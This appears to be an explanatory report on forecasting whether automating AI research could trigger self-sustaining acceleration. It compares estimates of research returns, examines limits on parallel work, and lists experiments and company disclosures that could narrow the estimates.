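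The history of AI companies is a closer comparison for AI-driven research than the history of the whole economy. Their total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and at the faster rate, staff would grow about tenfold in two years. But no company has gone from thousands of researchers to millions.

The usual equation is least believable for jumps of that size, because it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even an infinite number of the best AI researchers would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Trammell proposes instead that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", his term for methods of dividing up their work and combining the results.

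Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that today's methods can make use of at most 20 times today's effort. The usual equation and Trammell's rule then both imply that ten times the effort makes progress 3.2 times as fast. With a thousand times the effort, progress is 32 times as fast under the usual equation but 4.5 times as fast under Trammell's rule. Researchers could not distinguish the two using only data on increases of up to tenfold.

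The limit can rise, because researchers can also improve the methods, and Trammell's forecast depends on how fast they do so:

- If the methods improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecast holds.
- If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, though more gradually.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

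Trammell thinks the methods have usually kept pace, which would explain why historical data show little sign of a limit. His objection is a reason to lower the most extreme forecasts, but it hardly affects forecasts for the next doubling of effort.

### No field has automated all its researchers

Better chips have long helped engineers design the next chips, but people still did much of the work, so each improvement sped up only part of the research. If AI did all the research, every improvement to its software would speed up all the labour. Studies of past tools therefore provide little evidence about how strong this feedback could become, and forecasts that rely on them could underestimate the pace of progress.

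Full automation would also bring delays that human fields do not have. A company would have to train each new generation of AI researchers, and a training run can take three months or more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also warns that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Companies can respond by improving models after their main training run and by training them on their own attempts at problems with checkable answers, but nobody knows how much progress either method can sustain.

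The early months of automation could also mislead forecasters. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that need few resources to test, and some of those improvements have a limit that is soon reached. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. A company could progress rapidly at first and then slow down when only the parts that AI cannot easily improve are left.

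### Which fields economists study

Economists have estimated r for little more than a dozen cases, with values ranging from about 0.14 for corn to 5 for chips. Four of these cases are American crops, and their estimates are not independent because they share much of the same science and measurement methods.

The cases are not a random sample either. Studies of individual tools favour tools that worked, which makes the average tool look more useful than it is. Fields that run out of discoveries early tend to lose their funding before anyone can collect 40 years of data, so the fields that survive may overstate typical returns. But a field with a 40-year record has also had time to use up its easy discoveries, so its returns may understate the returns in a younger field such as AI.

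Studies of past research are also biased towards clear targets, where progress is easier to measure and probably easier to make. This bias matters more for forecasts of AI's wider usefulness than for forecasts of benchmark scores, which are themselves clear targets. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones.

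Data on national productivity and drug approvals avoid these biases because they reflect failed projects as well as successful ones. Both show research productivity falling, so correcting for the selection of tools and fields is more likely to lower a forecast than to raise it.

### Two comparison classes, two forecasts

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months. One forecaster treats this as an example of research in general and uses an r of 0.31, from the whole-economy values in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Another treats it as AI software research and uses the r of about 1.4 from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Both assume a λ of 0.5 and no other bottlenecks.

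| | Research in general (r = 0.31) | AI software (r = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the second doubling | 9.7 months | 4.1 months |
| Efficiency after 1 year | 3.6 times | 7.6 times |
| Efficiency after 2 years | 5.9 times | 133 times |
| Pace of progress after 2 years, compared with the start | 0.14 times | 2.0 times |

The two forecasters disagree only about which past fields AI research resembles, but one expects progress to nearly stall and the other expects its pace to double.

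AI software is the closer match, but its record covers little more than a decade, during which companies also added huge amounts of compute. When Ho and Whitfill correct for compute, their estimates of r fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and both classes then imply a slowdown. The record for the whole economy is much longer, but productivity depends on many things besides research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, also casts doubt on how well returns estimated in today's advanced economies apply to economies with different bottlenecks.

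A forecaster who cannot choose between the two values of r should give each a 50 per cent chance rather than average them. This means an even chance of a sixfold or a 133-fold gain after two years, and these call for very different preparations. The average, 0.86, would imply that a slowdown is certain and that the gain after two years is 27-fold.

Progress can also still be fast with a low r if effort keeps growing for other reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the economy's r and still forecasts a century of progress in less than a decade, because it predicts that AI's total cognitive labour will keep growing far faster than that of humans.

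### Keeping or discounting the historical prior

The best reason to keep using past research as a starting point for predicting AI-driven research is that the same pattern recurs in fields with little in common. Plant breeders, chip designers and chess programmers use different tools and measure success differently, but all have needed more and more effort to sustain the same percentage gains. Bottlenecks also recur. Cheaper screening did not make drugs cheaper to develop, and AlphaFold made a hard step easier, but the number of protein structures that biologists solved did not visibly rise. A pattern this widespread probably comes partly from the nature of research itself. AI systems that do research will also make the easy discoveries first and have to wait for experiments.

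The case for giving the past pattern less weight is that it comes partly from human limits. Fields have had to recruit weaker researchers, train them for longer and share out a fixed number of posts, and AI could avoid all three. *Explosive growth from AI automation* goes further in arguing that the difficulty of research is very unlikely to prevent explosive economic growth. If computers that can do a person's job become cheap enough, the economy can add labour quickly even when returns to research are poor. But this argument is about total output, so an economy could grow that way while each field advanced slowly.

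These arguments support keeping the direction of the historical results but putting less weight on their size. AI research will probably have a λ below 1 and a β above 0, as most human fields do. For increases in effort of up to about tenfold, the historical exponents are a reasonable starting point, with a wider range. For a thousandfold increase, forecasters would do better to run the forecast both with and without a limit on parallel work, and to put little confidence in either result.

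### What experiments could measure

AI agents make it possible to measure λ directly. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Every group would start from the same point, which helps separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of rising difficulty. Suppose 10 agents progress 3 times as fast as one, and 100 progress 9 times as fast. Both results fit a λ of 0.48, which implies 1,000 agents would be 27 times as fast. If they are only 10 times as fast, they have reached a limit.

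This would cost far less than an experiment with human teams, because the model is small and the researchers are software. But the result might not apply to problems that are harder to define or need large training runs.

Ho and Whitfill suggest randomising compute budgets to show how much compute matters. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments. The most informative of these tests need as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could carry them out. Other experiments would measure how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms, which existing studies can only infer from published papers. Ho and Whitfill add that better evidence will not help much if the model of research is wrong.

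### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could share without running any experiments. The most useful is the division of research spending among staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. If companies spend efficiently, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so

growth in research effort = sum of (share of spending × growth rate) over all inputs

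Suppose that in a year staff double, experiment compute triples, compute for AI researchers rises tenfold and software efficiency triples. If staff account for 40 per cent of spending, experiment compute for 50 per cent and compute for AI researchers for 10 per cent, research effort grows 2.9-fold and r is 1.04. If the shares are instead 30, 40 and 30 per cent, effort grows 3.8-fold and r is 0.82. Data on spending shares, which companies already hold, could therefore move the estimate of r across the threshold of 1. If companies do not spend efficiently, the shares reflect only what managers believe each input is worth.

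Cunningham and colleagues also ask for:

- staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and show seniority
- the training compute of models released since 2024
- estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, to show how much progress depends on large training runs
- a randomised trial of how much productivity rises when staff get a more capable model

The trial would help measure how much each gain in capability adds to research effort, which is the least certain part of the test for self-sustaining acceleration. It would also slow research the most, because some staff would have to work with a weaker model.

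Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and assess how practical each would be. Six of them bear on the parameters that forecasters need:

| Measure | What it would help to identify | Cost or obstacle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | Skilled participants are expensive | Results are hard to compare over time |
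| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Growth in software efficiency | May require extra training runs | Does not show what caused the gain |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks AI has taken over | Tracking software and staff privacy | Time spent is a poor guide to output |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Human research effort | Cheap to count, but performance is hard to compare | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
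| How companies divide their compute | Growth in experiments and AI labour | Companies already track it, but it is commercially sensitive | Companies may use different categories |
| Compute's share of research spending | The relative weight of compute and labour | Cheap, from existing accounts | Also changes with chip prices |

Chan and colleagues warn that companies, which would collect most of these figures themselves, might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Outside organisations could check the figures or run the surveys, at extra cost.

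Most of the measures also describe automation that has already happened, so they may not show when further automation would matter most. If AI did almost every task but people still had to choose the direction of research, the measures would show high automation and little acceleration. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the automation figures. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, with σ at 0.5, increasing α from 95 to 99 per cent raises the ceiling on research capacity 25-fold.
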